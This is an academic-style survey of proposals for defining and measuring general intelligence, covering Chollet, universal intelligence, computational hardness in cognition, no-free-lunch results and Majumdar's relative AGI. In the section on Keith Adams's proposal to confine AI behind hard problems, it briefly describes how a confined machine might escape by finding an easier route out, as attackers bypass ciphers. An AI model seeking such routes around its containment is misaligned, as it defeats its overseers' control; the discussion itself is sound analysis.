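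These figures don't show why B fails. It might be a specialist that solves every numerical task and no verbal ones, in which case its successes have little to do with the difficulty scale. Or it might have a 60% chance of solving any task on each try. If the tries are independent and a user can check the answers, three tries would raise its success rate to about 94% at every level, and most people would prefer it to A. Trying again would not help the specialist. Ranking the two systems therefore requires more information than the curve provides.

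### Skill and the speed of learning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how skilled it already is. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, summarizes this definition as the ability to generalise and acquire new skills, and adds that for Chollet an AGI is a system that does this at least as well as a human.

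Chollet rejects skill alone as a measure of intelligence because developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill at a given task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. The result shows little about how the system would cope with a task they hadn't prepared it for. Suppose two chess programs start with the same built-in knowledge and reach the same strength, one after ten million practice games and the other after ten thousand. A test of strength would rate them equal, but Chollet's measure would rate the second far higher. Roughly, a system gets more credit the further it has to generalise beyond what it was given, and less credit the more knowledge and experience it needed.

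By the same reasoning, if A reached its 50% after seeing ten worked examples and B needed a million to reach 60%, Chollet would have good reason to call A more intelligent.

Universal intelligence already rewards some learning. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and the sooner it finds out, the more reward it can collect. Legg and Hutter therefore say that their measure tests how efficiently an agent uses data, though not how efficiently it computes. But Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could score very well by memorizing the ideal agent's first moves, which is the kind of built-in skill that Chollet wanted to exclude.

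Chollet's proposal makes the score depend on how much a system knew at the start, which is difficult to measure. Nobody can say, for instance, how many bits of useful knowledge a newborn inherits from evolution. He responded by using test tasks that rely only on basic knowledge that people share, such as the idea of an object or of counting, so that testers can assume roughly the same starting point. Even so, people mean more by intelligence than learning speed. A patient choosing between two surgeons, for example, wants the more skilful one and has little reason to ask which learned faster.

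### The choice of reference machine

The length of the shortest program that produces an object, its Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the programming language. In the theory, the reference machine, a universal computer that runs the programs, determines the language. Changing the machine alters the Kolmogorov complexity of any object by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. A translator of a thousand bits hardly matters for a file of a million bits. In Υ, however, environments with short programs get nearly all the weight, and shortening an environment's program by 20 bits multiplies its weight by about a million.

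Leike and Hutter show how badly this can go wrong for AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI gives every possible environment a prior probability based on the environment's complexity, updates on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence on its own reference machine. Leike and Hutter construct an environment where rewards depend only on the agent's first action. If the agent takes the action AIXI would take, it gets no reward for ever, and otherwise it gets the maximum reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99.9% of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

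They also prove that for any policy a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, some reference machine gives that policy a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. It does this by heavily weighting an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

Legg and Hutter had already conceded that relative scores can change with the reference machine. They expected switching between simple machines to have little effect for highly intelligent agents, and they suggested allowing only machines of limited complexity. Nobody has found a way to single out a "natural" machine and exclude the rigged ones. Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. One could instead require short translators to and from some accepted machine, but as Leike and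 Hutter observe, this leaves open which machine to accept. A rigged machine can also be close to an ordinary one in one direction. For example, a machine that makes AIXI stick to a chosen policy whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine.

These proofs show that Υ is a family of measures, one for each machine, so anyone using it has to specify the machine. But the proofs rely on machines designed to produce absurd results, and the rankings of familiar systems might still be the same under two ordinary programming languages.

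Bennett extends the complaint to Chollet, whose measure also uses Kolmogorov complexity. He argues that scoring software by itself makes little sense, since its success also depends on the hardware and the surroundings. His own rule is that one system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other does and some more. This requires no weights, but it often can't rank two systems. A and B are an example, because B solves some tasks above level 5 and misses some below it.

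Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to universal intelligence on different grounds, citing it as a definition that treats a question about values as purely technical. Legg and Hutter had claimed that their measure involves no subjective criteria. The ten-level example supports the critics, because the data don't determine whether the pass mark should be 50% or 80%. That choice depends on how much harm a failure does.

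### Computing the score

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, although they can never check for every regularity. If the definition only required passing a fixed list of tests, a patterned sequence built to pass them would count as random.

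To estimate Υ, a tester could generate random programs, treat them as environments, and weight the agent's result in each by the length of its program. She could also work upwards from the shortest programs, since these contribute most, but she would have to reset the agent's memory each time in case it learned the order. Bennett reports that both Legg and Hutter's measure and AIXI have working approximations.

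Such an estimate covers only the environments the tester has sampled. It also uses the length of the program she generated for each environment, which may not be the shortest. In practice, it is a benchmark with an unusual way of choosing questions. It may still be useful, but two testers who use different languages or sample sizes can get different rankings, and neither can check her results against the true value.

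### Short programs for hard problems

Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of a program and ignores its running time. Consider an environment that multiplies two large random primes and rewards the agent for naming them. A short program can generate this environment, so it gets considerable weight in Υ. A short program can also solve it by trying every possible divisor, but if the product has 300 digits and the primes are of similar size, that takes up to about 10¹⁵⁰ divisions. An agent that carries them out still gets full marks under Υ, because the environment doesn't advance until the agent acts.

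Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure that includes running time, such as Levin's Kt or Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Speed Prior". They wanted a computable measure, and they also thought it sensible not to call a program simple if it takes an enormous time to run. This change does not solve the problem with the primes, because that environment, like the cipher in the LessWrong debate, runs quickly.

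Applying Kt to the solution, as Hernández-Orallo does, comes closer. The base-2 logarithm of 10¹⁵⁰ is about 498, so the running time of trial division adds about 498 units to the difficulty. But the formula treats one extra bit of program as equal to a doubling of the running time, so a program that is 100 bits longer has to be more than 10³⁰ times faster to get a lower Kt. The best factoring programs are thousands of bits longer than trial division, and their speed can save at most about 498 units. Kt therefore ranks trial division above them, even though it would never finish in practice.

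A time limit corrects this. If the agent must answer within a year, trial division is no longer acceptable, and the difficulty of the task becomes roughly the length of a program that is fast enough, if there is one. The rating then depends on the time limit as well as the tolerance.

Hernández-Orallo warns against confusing his scale with computational complexity. The difficulty of finding a method for sorting lists is separate from how the method's running time grows with the length of the list. A task with a high Kt need not be NP-hard, and an NP-hard problem can have a low Kt if the instances in the test are small. W. D. Smith, who proposed another formal test of intelligence in 2006, admitted only problems in P. Legg and Hutter objected that agents would surely be more intelligent if a breakthrough allowed them to solve some difficult problems in NP as well, and that a definition should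 not exclude such problems merely because they are impractical today.

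## The case for worst-case hardness as a limit on minds

Smith excluded problems outside P from his test of intelligence. Some cognitive scientists also want to exclude them from theories of the human mind, because a mind has limited time and can't do what no physical system could do. They accept that people cope with ordinary cases, but they think a theory of the mind should explain why those cases are easy. They use worst-case analysis to find theories that fail to do so.

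### The tractable cognition thesis

Cognitive scientists often describe a mental ability as a function, a rule that pairs each possible input with an output. A theory of vision, for instance, might pair patterns of light on the retina with the objects a person sees. Such a theory describes what the mind computes, but not how. The tractable cognition thesis is that a system with human resources must be able to compute this function in a reasonable time. In *Tractable Cognition* (2003), Iris van Rooij credits Marcello Frixione (2001) with one of the first explicit arguments for using complexity theory in this way. She calls his version the P-Cognition thesis, because he took "reasonable" to mean polynomial. If he is right and P and NP differ, a theory that gives people an NP-hard ability can't be correct for every situation it is meant to cover.

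The thesis doesn't depend on knowing how fast the brain is, because speed makes little difference when the number of steps grows exponentially with input size. According to *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing* (van Rooij, 2015), if the brain carried out 1,000 steps a second, a method that takes 2ⁿ steps for an input of size n would need 12 days for size 30 and 35 millennia for size 50. A brain a million times faster would need about 13 days for size 50, but tens of millennia for size 70.

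An intractable theory may still be nearly right. Van Rooij's 2015 paper describes theories that overgeneralise: they are correct for the inputs people can handle but also cover inputs people can't. *Theory Before the Test* gives the example of an animal choosing which food sites to visit. The general theory is intractable, but it becomes tractable if it is restricted to animals that can deal with at most five sites, or to animals that can deal with more as long as each site has enough food. An experiment could show which restriction is correct, because the animal should do badly with more than five sites under the first and when food is scarce under the second.

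### Why heuristics are not an easy way out

Van Rooij and colleagues object to defending an unchanged theory by saying that the brain computes the function with a heuristic. They argue that this makes the explanation inconsistent, because the theory and the heuristic predict different responses wherever the heuristic errs. A researcher who believes the brain uses a heuristic should change the theory to describe what the heuristic does.

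A defender might answer that the errors are too few to matter. Van Rooij and colleagues respond that the method can't make only finitely many errors, because a programmer could then store the right answers in a table and have a fast method for an NP-hard problem. This is correct, but an infinite set can still be sparse. For example, there are infinitely many powers of ten, but only seven from one to a million.

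Another defence is that the heuristic always comes close to the right answer. Van Rooij and colleagues test this on the philosopher Paul Thagard's theory of coherence. In this theory, some pairs of propositions belong together and others conflict, and people accept or reject propositions so as to satisfy as many of these constraints as possible. Finding the best combination is NP-hard. Suppose a fast heuristic always classified at least 97 of 100 propositions correctly. Reversing every group of up to three propositions in its answer, and keeping the most coherent result, would always find the best combination after checking only 166,751. This method stays fast for larger sets if the maximum number of errors is fixed. So unless P equals NP, no fast heuristic can keep its errors below a fixed number on every set.

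This proof measures closeness by how many propositions the heuristic classifies correctly. It is easier to come close to the maximum coherence. Tossing a coin to accept or reject each proposition satisfies half the constraints on average, because any two propositions get the same verdict half the time. If people need only moderately coherent beliefs, the task may be easy. Van Rooij would reply that the theory should then specify how much coherence is enough, and that its author should check whether the new version is tractable.

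Weaker versions of a problem can be just as hard as the original. Van Rooij and colleagues use satisfiability to make this point against Cherniak and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who had suggested that the difficulty comes from demanding perfect reasoning or the best possible choice. A formula in this problem is a list of clauses, each true if at least one of its alternatives is true. Satisfying half the clauses is easy, because every clause is true under at least one of any assignment of true and false and its opposite, so one of the two assignments satisfies at least half. But if the reasoner may choose any standard for "good enough", she may require every clause to be true, which is the original problem.

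Lowering the standard to better than random guessing doesn't help either. If a fast method had a 60% chance of judging correctly whether a formula is satisfiable, for every formula and with independent errors on each run, the majority verdict of 101 runs would be right about 98% of the time. More runs would bring the accuracy as close to 100% as desired. Hardly any expert believes that such a method exists.

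All these weaker standards still have to be met on every instance, so the proofs don't refute the claim that people succeed on most of the instances they meet. Van Rooij argues in her thesis that if hard inputs occur in practice, they matter, and if they don't, the theory should exclude them. But some hard inputs may occur rarely, and people may fail on them. A theory could include those inputs and predict the failures. Van Rooij is still right to ask for more than a success rate, because if nobody can explain what makes the ordinary instances easy, there is little reason to expect success on the next one.

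### When only one feature of the input is costly

One answer is that the difficulty of a problem often depends on a single feature of the input, which is usually small. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a feature k if some method solves every instance in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant and f depends only on k. The number of steps may grow very quickly with k, but for any given k it grows only polynomially with n.

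Suppose a host has 1,000 possible guests and wants to leave out at most k of them so that no two of the rest have quarrelled. This problem, known as vertex cover, is NP-hard. If k is 10, checking every group of ten would mean looking at about 2.6 × 10²³ groups. But she can instead pick any two guests who have quarrelled. At least one of them must be left out, so she tries leaving out each in turn, and in each case picks another quarrel among the remaining guests. She stops after ten exclusions. Ten choices with two options each give at most 1,024 combinations, and if checking each takes about 1,000 steps, the total is about a million steps.

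At 10,000 steps a second, van Rooij calculates, this takes less than two minutes. Doubling the number of guests would only double the time, but raising k to 20 would increase it to 29 hours, and raising k to 40 would increase it to about 3,500 years. A host who has planned dozens of large parties without trouble has therefore succeeded because her friends seldom quarrel, not because she has found a fast method for the general problem.

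Small numbers don't always help in this way. Choosing k guests so that everyone else knows at least one of them looks like a similar problem, but experts believe it has no method of this kind. The definition also allows f to be any function, including one that is already astronomical at k = 10. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) therefore warns that calling such problems "efficiently solvable" takes some judgement.

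Van Rooij proposes replacing Frixione's thesis with the more permissive thesis that human abilities are fixed-parameter tractable for features that are small in practice. The evidence is encouraging but mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on how people learn categories, understand sentences and reason about one another. In several cases, van Rooij's thesis holds where Frixione's fails. In one case of social reasoning, though, the tasks that seemed hardest for people were not the hardest according to complexity theory.

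### Safe languages and useful ones

AI researchers had argued earlier about worst-case guarantees when designing programs that store knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Such a program usually serves a larger system, like one that diagnoses illnesses, and that system has to wait for its answers. In *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, Brachman and Levesque (1984) studied one basic task of these programs, deciding whether one description covers another, as "doctor" covers "doctor with two children". They found that the amount of computation this takes is "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the description language.

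A program can reason easily in a simple language that can express "all her friends are doctors". But if the language can also single out some of the friends, as in "all her friends with children are doctors", the program may have to reason by cases. For example, if all Ann's friends with children are doctors, and all her friends whose children are all lawyers are doctors too, then all her friends are doctors. The first statement covers the friends with children, and the second covers those without, since someone with no children has no child who isn't a lawyer. Each such division can double the number of cases, so 20 of them can create about a million.

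Brachman and Levesque proposed leaving out of the language any expressions that could make reasoning slow, so that every answer would be both correct and prompt. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, replied that such restrictions made supposedly general-purpose languages too weak for general use. They thought worst-case running time was the wrong measure of a reasoner's usefulness, and wanted designers to weigh the value of an answer against the computation needed to get it. Restricting the language can also shift work to its users, since a doctor who can't state a fact in it still has to take that fact into account and may have to do the reasoning herself.

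A system that always answers within a second but can't express one question in ten fails a thousand times more often than one that can express every question but takes too long on one in 10,000. If all failures are equally bad, the second system is clearly better. But in a system that monitors intensive care patients, a late answer could be fatal, while a question rejected at once can go straight to a nurse, so a guaranteed response time may be worth having. OWL 2, a later standard for describing knowledge on the web, provides for both needs, with a full language that can require a great deal of computation in the worst case and restricted versions that allow reasoning in polynomial time.

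Doyle and Patil's objection is strong when applied to intelligence in general, because people constantly take on questions without knowing whether they can answer them. Someone who refused every question that might take too long would be reliable but not very intelligent.

### Whether hardness divides the mind into modules

Some theorists argue that the mind must consist of many specialised modules, each with access to only a little information. They reason that a mind that could use any belief to answer any question would face an intractable search.

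Richard Samuels objected in 2005 that worst-case intractability doesn't support this inference. A process may be too slow on some inputs and still be fast on the ones people encounter. A reasoner that can use any of its beliefs also doesn't have to consult all of them, just as a librarian can fetch any of a million books without reading the rest. Van Rooij and colleagues list Samuels among those who are too optimistic about heuristics, and their criticism is fair if he meant to explain how people compute an intractable function. But to counter the argument for modules, he only has to show that a general reasoner could do something useful in time.

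Restricting information can make a task harder, contrary to what one would expect from the argument for modules. Van Rooij's thesis reports that John Tsotsos found visual search to be NP-complete when it relies only on the image. He made the problem easier by using the viewer's knowledge of what to look for to narrow the search.

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that theories based on modules or collections of simple heuristics only move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution, which then has to find a good design. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* illustrates the difficulty with the rule of guessing that the more famous competitor will win. A researcher can easily think of a setting where fame goes with success and the rule works well, but this doesn't show that evolution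 or learning could easily find the rule. The same difficulty applies to the idea that the most important heuristics are those for finding new heuristics, because that search can also be intractable. Intractability doesn't show that the search fails in practice, however, since evolution had a very long time and didn't need the best design.

### Whether hardness limits machine intelligence

Several writers have argued that hardness will also keep machines from becoming much more capable than people. Ramez Naam, a technologist and novelist quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, responded to the idea that an AI could design a better AI, which would design a still better one, and so on. He thought that creating a mind twice as intelligent was probably more than twice as hard. He estimated that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its human designers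 could produce a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

That estimate seems to leave out the fact that the designers, with an intelligence of 1, had already built an AI with an intelligence of 2. Naam's follow-up article includes this in its model. Under the square rule, the difficulty of building the first AI was 2², or 4. An AI twice as able can overcome a difficulty of 8 in the same time, so it builds a successor with an intelligence of √8, or about 2.8. The next two AIs reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4. If difficulty grows exponentially, intelligence levels off at about 3.1. Naam concluded that there would be no runaway growth.

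Gwern Branwen (a pseudonym) replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the growth can matter without being endless. Even in Naam's model, the series ends with a machine three or four times as intelligent as the team that started it. The model also holds computing power fixed, as Naam partly acknowledged. Under the square rule, doubling the computing power raises the limit from 4 to 8. Complexity theory also doesn't supply the square rule. It relates running time to input size, and nobody has shown that a mind's intelligence behaves like input size.

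Gwern then set out the general argument from hardness, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are NP-hard or worse.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. So the best agent can solve instances only slightly larger than others can.
4. Solving slightly larger instances brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run.

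Conclusion: even the most intelligent AI will make little difference.

He considers each of these premises questionable or false. He answers the claim that most tasks are hard by pointing out that the proofs usually concern exact answers to every instance of a general problem, whereas an agent can often settle for an approximation or a special case. Sorting by comparing items takes on the order of n log n steps, but a teacher sorting exam papers marked from 0 to 100 can put each one on the pile for its mark, which takes about n steps. An agent can also change its surroundings. A warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Go on boards of unlimited size is at least as hard as any problem in NP, yet programs beat the best human players. But some useful tasks, such as breaking a good cipher, are probably hard on nearly every instance and don't allow approximate answers.

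For tasks like these, the claim that agents can solve only small instances is also plausible. Whether the best agent gains only a little depends on how the agents differ. Gwern stresses that faster hardware and better code can speed up a program by several orders of magnitude. If running time grows as n², where n is the input size, a millionfold speedup allows inputs a thousand times as large. If it grows as 2ⁿ, the same speedup adds only about 20 to n, and going from 50 to 100 would take about 10¹⁵ times the computing power. The sceptics are therefore right about speed in the exponential case, but they are wrong about better methods, because a method taking 1.1ⁿ steps can handle an input of size 363 in the time that one taking 2ⁿ steps needs for an input of size 50.

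Complexity theory doesn't support the premises about rewards and long-run effects, because it measures the resources needed to find a solution, not what the solution is worth. Gwern gives many counterexamples. A shipping company would gain a major advantage by cutting the last 1–2% of waste from its routes, because its profit margin is only a few per cent. The human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and each extra neuron may well have added less than the one before, but humans have still transformed the planet. Small advantages can also add up. Gwern calculates from player ratings that the 2016 chess program Komodo would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Not every small advantage grows like this, so anyone defending either premise would have to study the particular task and what its results are worth.

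### Replacing intelligence with hardness

In the 2025 Pebblebed essay *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research laboratory, argues that debates about superintelligent machines rest on intuitions about what "smart" means. He thinks nobody has a definition of intelligence that they can use to prove theorems or calculate what an intelligent system can do. By contrast, computer scientists can prove that a problem is NP-hard, and the result applies to every program, however clever. Adams suggests building barriers around AI systems out of hard problems, as cryptographers do to protect messages, and expects naturally occurring hard problems to confine those systems even without such barriers.

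His complaint about the word "intelligence" is partly justified, since researchers still disagree about how to define it. But his claim that nobody can prove theorems about any definition is too strong. Leike and Hutter proved several about universal intelligence, some of which revealed problems with that measure.

Adams's barriers would also require more than NP-hardness, because a barrier, like a cipher, has to be hard to break almost every time. His examples include planning the shortest round trip through a list of cities, but programs routinely find excellent routes for real lists. Attackers can also get round a good cipher without breaking it. Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has done this by intercepting computers in the post, tapping cables and obtaining secret keys. A machine shut in by a hard problem might likewise look for an easier problem whose solution also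 lets it out. Adams admits that he has no precise way to apply cryptography's methods to AI safety.

His proposal is even less suited to defining intelligence. Complexity theory classifies problems, not the minds that solve them. He counts this as an advantage, but it means we can't use the theory to tell which of two minds is more intelligent. For example, the hardness of chess is the same whether a beginner or a grandmaster is playing.

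## The case that general intelligence means nothing without a named set of tasks

Ranking two minds means comparing how well they do on particular instances. People who defend heuristics want those instances to be typical, but whether an instance is typical depends on where the instances come from. A list that is already in order is typical of what a payroll office sorts each month, but almost never turns up among shuffled lists. Some critics conclude that "general intelligence" has no meaning until someone names a set of tasks and says how likely each is to come up. Two obvious ways to avoid naming a set are to count every possible task equally or to give simple tasks more weight.

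### Counting every task equally

If every possible task counts equally, no learner is better than any other. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, which several researchers proved in different forms in the 1990s. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) credits Wolpert and Schaffer with a version in which every learner is right about exactly 50% of the cases it hasn't seen, on average over all ways of sorting cases into two classes.

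An example with three cases shows why. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each case, so there are eight possible functions, from 000 to 111. A learner sees the first two values and guesses the third. A "follower" guesses whichever value it has seen more often, or 0 if it has seen one of each. A "contrarian" guesses the opposite of the follower.

| First two values | Functions that fit | Follower's guess | Follower is right on | Contrarian is right on |
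|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 0 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 0 | 010 | 011 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 0 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 1 | 111 | 110 |

Whatever two values the learner sees, two of the eight functions still fit them, and those two disagree about the third value. Any guess is right for one and wrong for the other, so every learner guesses correctly for four of the eight functions. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses this theorem to argue that an ability to learn any task from data can't define AGI.

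The usual reply is that the world is nothing like an equal mixture of all functions. Lattimore and Hutter point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) that if all functions are equally likely, past cases are no evidence about new ones. After a thousand years of blue skies, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one. Nearly all the functions in the mixture are noise. A function that assigns 0 or 1 to each of 100 cases is a string of 100 bits, and fewer than one in a thousand such strings can be described in fewer than 90 bits.

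The tie between learners also disappears when some functions are more likely than others. Suppose 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six functions have 1/12 each. The follower is then right two thirds of the time and the contrarian one third.

This reply shows that equal weights are a bad model of the world, but not which weights are right. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 essay, dismisses the no-free-lunch theorems as uninteresting because an intelligence only has to do well in almost all environments. But "almost all" also depends on a distribution, and if every function counts equally, almost all of them are noise.

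### Giving simple tasks more weight

The best-known candidate for a neutral distribution is the universal distribution, which appears in Bogdanov and Trevisan's theorem about short descriptions. Each extra bit of description halves an input's weight. Up to a constant factor, the universal distribution gives every input at least as much weight as any computable distribution does, which is why *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* presents it as a starting point that accounts for "maximal ignorance".

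*Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity* (Li and Vitányi, 1992) proved that, under this distribution, the average running time of any method that finishes on every input is within a constant factor of its worst-case running time. For example, quicksort's average running time rises from the order of n log n to the order of n². Under the same distribution, no method for an NP-complete problem is fast on average unless P equals NP.

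The proof runs as follows:

1. For each size n, find the input on which the method takes longest. If several tie, take the first in alphabetical order.
2. Define a new distribution, P, that gives this one input all the weight that the universal distribution gives to inputs of size n.
3. A single program can specify P for every n, because it can run the method on all inputs of each size and pick out the slowest.
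4. The universal distribution therefore gives the slowest input at least 1/c of the weight that P gives it, where c depends on the length of that program but not on n.
5. So the slowest input keeps at least 1/c of the weight of its size, and the average running time is at least 1/c of the worst.

An input that someone constructs to defeat a method is thus not rare under the universal distribution. Li and Vitányi thought averages under this distribution were more meaningful than averages over equally likely inputs, because real inputs usually come from some computable process. They concluded that worst-case analysis has considerable practical importance.

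The constant c weakens that conclusion, because it doubles with every extra bit in the program that specifies P. If the program is 20 bits long, c is about a million. For a list of a million items, quicksort's worst case is 500 billion comparisons, so the theorem guarantees an average of at least about 500,000, which is fewer than quicksort needs for any list of that length. With a 100-bit program, the guaranteed minimum would exceed quicksort's ordinary average only for lists of more than 10³² items. A quicksort that always picks the first item as its pivot has a higher average than this minimum, because its slowest input is a sorted list, which is very easy to describe. As Li and Vitányi note, the easier the worst inputs are to describe, the closer the average comes to the worst case.

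The theorem is also much weaker for scores than for running times, because a running time has no upper limit. Suppose a system scores 1 on every input except one of each size, where it scores 0. If c is a million and the bad input has exactly its guaranteed share of the weight, the average score is 0.999999, although the worst-case score is 0. Bogdanov and Trevisan present a version of the theorem that covers wrong answers, but it applies only to error rates below 1/n³.

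The universal distribution may also fail to describe typical inputs because some inputs with short descriptions are too hard to find. For example, "the slowest input of 100 bits" is a short description, but finding that input by trial would mean running the method about 10³⁰ times, which no person and presumably no natural process could do. *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions* (Antunes and Fortnow, 2005) therefore considers a version that counts only programs that finish within a time limit. An efficient process can generate inputs from this distribution, assuming that certain problems are hard enough.

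An input's computational depth, d, is the length of the shortest fast program for it minus the length of its shortest program of any speed. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) gives a result that uses this measure, along with a variant that needs no unproved assumption. The result is that a problem is easy on average for every distribution that an efficient process can generate if and only if some method solves each input of size n in about 2^(O(d + log n)) steps. If d is close to 0, this is polynomial in n.

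A list of a million identical items has almost no depth because a short program prints it quickly, and a random list has almost none because no program for it is much shorter than the list itself. A method for such a problem has to be fast on both, and can be slow only on deep inputs, which have short descriptions that take a very long time to expand. This standard again separates average-case from worst-case performance, as defenders of heuristics wanted. But it still requires success on everything that efficient processes produce, including messages in a strong cipher, and someone has to choose the time limit.

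The universal distribution also depends on the choice of programming language, a weakness that Leike and Hutter showed in universal intelligence. Preferring simple tasks therefore rules out many distributions, such as an equal mixture of all functions, but still leaves more than one.

### AGI as a relation

Majumdar responds by making the choice of distribution part of the definition. On his account, "this system is an AGI" is incomplete, just as "Lisbon is nearer" is. A complete claim specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a way of scoring and a resource budget. The system has to meet nine conditions. The main one, breadth, is that its score on a randomly drawn task reaches a pass mark with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated failure rate. The others concern learning within a task, gains from earlier tasks, combining tasks, robustness, autonomy, tool use,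 accurate confidence and obeying constraints.

Some of these conditions have strange results. One requires that access to tools raise the system's average score by a fixed amount. Scores cannot exceed 1, so a system that earned full marks on every task without tools would not count as an AGI.

One of Majumdar's theorems shows that requiring a high average under every possible distribution of tasks, instead of naming one distribution, is equivalent to the worst-case standard. The possible distributions include one that puts all its weight on the system's worst task, so the lowest average is the score on that task.

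He claims that an arbitrarily small change in the task distribution can stop a system from being an AGI. The argument relies on what he calls cliff sets, groups of tasks that the system fails and that a small shift in the distribution can reach. Giving one such task a share η of the probability, and scaling down everything else to make room, produces a new distribution. It differs from the old one by at most η in total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any group of tasks. The failure rate is now at least η, so if η is greater than δ, the system no longer meets the breadth condition.

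The proof is correct, but it doesn't support the words "arbitrarily small", because η has to be greater than δ. In general, a shift of size ε can't raise the failure rate by more than ε. If the definition tolerates 5% failures and the system fails 1% of the time, only a shift of more than four percentage points can change whether the system meets the definition.

The same holds for average scores when each task is scored between 0 and 1. A shift of size ε moves a share ε of the probability from some tasks to others. Since no two scores differ by more than 1, the average changes by at most ε. If the pass mark is 0.75, a system that averages 0.80 still passes after any shift smaller than 0.05. A system that averages 0.751 could fail after a much smaller shift, but any exam with a pass mark has the same problem with students who barely pass.

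But total variation is a poor measure of some changes, because it treats two tasks as completely different even if they differ by one word. Suppose a tester slightly rewords every question in an exam. The old and new exams have no question in common, so their total variation distance is 1, and the average score could change by any amount. Wasserstein distance accounts for similarity by measuring how much probability has to move and how far. If each reworded question is at a distance of 0.01 from the original, the Wasserstein distance between the exams is only 0.01. Majumdar defines this distance but doesn't use it in any of his theorems.

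Using it would partly rescue his claim. If the system answers every original question correctly and fails every reworded one, a shift of 0.01 takes its average from 1 to 0, however far it was from the pass mark. But this requires failures right beside most of the tasks the system meets, and a single failing task somewhere in the family isn't enough. If the score never changes by more than L per unit of distance between tasks, a shift of size w changes the average by at most L × w, so with L = 2, a shift of 0.01 changes it by at most 0.02. A tester can reword the questions to investigate whether a system is this fragile.

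Several of Majumdar's other conclusions go further than his proofs:

- He argues that no system satisfies the robustness condition if some permitted change to the tasks harms its performance with any probability above zero. That follows only if the condition tolerates no failures at all. If it tolerates 5% and the change harms 1% of tasks, the system satisfies it.
- He bounds the average gap between a system's scores on practice tasks and on new ones by √(2I/n), where n is the number of practice tasks and I is the information the system retains about them. With I = 50 and n = 10,000, the gap is at most 0.1. He infers that practice scores are poor evidence of broad ability if I is small, but the formula implies the opposite, because a small I makes the gap small.
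- He argues that no program can decide, for every system, whether it is an AGI, and so a system can't certify its own successors. He relies on Rice's theorem, which covers all programs, including those that never stop. His systems have to stay within a budget. If the budget limits running time and there are finitely many tasks, a tester can simply run the system on all of them.

If there are too many tasks to run, a tester can draw a random sample. With 1,000 tasks, the observed failure rate is within five percentage points of the true rate at least 98% of the time. That leaves real doubt only about systems whose failure rate is close to the threshold.

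Majumdar is right that a claim of general competence depends on a choice of tasks, but such a claim can be meaningful without an exact distribution over them. If one system scores higher than another on every task in a family, it has the higher average under every distribution over that family. People's abilities are also correlated, which makes their rankings less sensitive to how the tasks are weighted. Rankings depend more on the weights when a system's abilities are uneven. Suppose Ann scores 80 in mathematics and 70 in languages, while Ben scores 60 and 50. Ann is ahead whatever the weights. A machine that scores 95 and 20 beats Ann only if mathematics carries more than about 77% of the weight.

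### Whether people are general

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis disagreed publicly about whether even people have general intelligence. LeCun held that human intelligence is specialized. Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He called brains "extremely general".

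Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at greater length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution fitted people for the tasks that mattered to their survival, and that people think their own intelligence is general only because they can't see their blind spots. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computers beat him easily.

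According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis and Musk meant that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. In that sense people probably are general, since someone with unlimited paper and patience can carry out any program. But a laptop with unlimited memory is general in that sense too, and nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, adds that a universal computer usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than that machine does, and might therefore be considered much less intelligent. Someone who carried out one step a second would need about 32 years to do what a computer running a billion steps a second does in one second.

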